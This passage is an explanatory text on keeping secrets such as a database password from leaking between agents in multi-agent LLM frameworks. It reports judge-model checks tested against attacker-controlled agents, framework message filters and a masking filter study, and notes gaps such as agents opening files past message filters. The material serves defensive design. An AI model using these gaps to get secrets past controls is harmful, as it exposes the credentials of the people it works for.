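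Another approach is to predict which agents a fact will reach before releasing it. In *Judging Before Propagation*, Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026) had a judge model make this prediction from the planned workflow. They tested the approach on 144 tasks with four agents each, one or two of them under an attacker's control.

| Protection | Unauthorised disclosures per run | Questions answered correctly |
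|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| Check each transfer separately | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| Release the fact, but remove it before it reaches an unauthorised agent | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Withhold the fact if any later agent shouldn't have it | 0.62 | 77.9% |

In the to-do team, the third method would give the programmer the password and remove it from messages to the tester. The fourth would also withhold it from the programmer, who needs it.

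These results used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, accuracy under the last two methods fell to 68.4% and 62.2%. The checks used 133,000 to 145,000 extra tokens per run with GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Controls in the three frameworks

Developers can use AutoGen's private conversations and message filters, CrewAI's context lists and memory scopes, and MetaGPT's subscriptions to limit what each agent receives. But if a permitted message, output or memory record contains a secret, such as a password, the receiving agent still gets it. In CrewAI, a developer could write a guardrail that checks the text of a task's output and rejects it if it contains the password.

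El Yagoubi and colleagues built a more general filter for CrewAI and LangChain. It masked private details that the receiving agent didn't need, both in messages and in memory. On 120 tasks, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the additional failures were on tasks where the agents had a legitimate need to share the data.

A filter on messages doesn't stop an agent from opening a file that contains the secret, so developers also have to limit each agent's tools. The simplest way to protect the database password is to keep it out of every agent's context. The programmer's model can use a tool to request a database query, and ordinary code can supply the password and return only the result. The support agent doesn't need the query tool.
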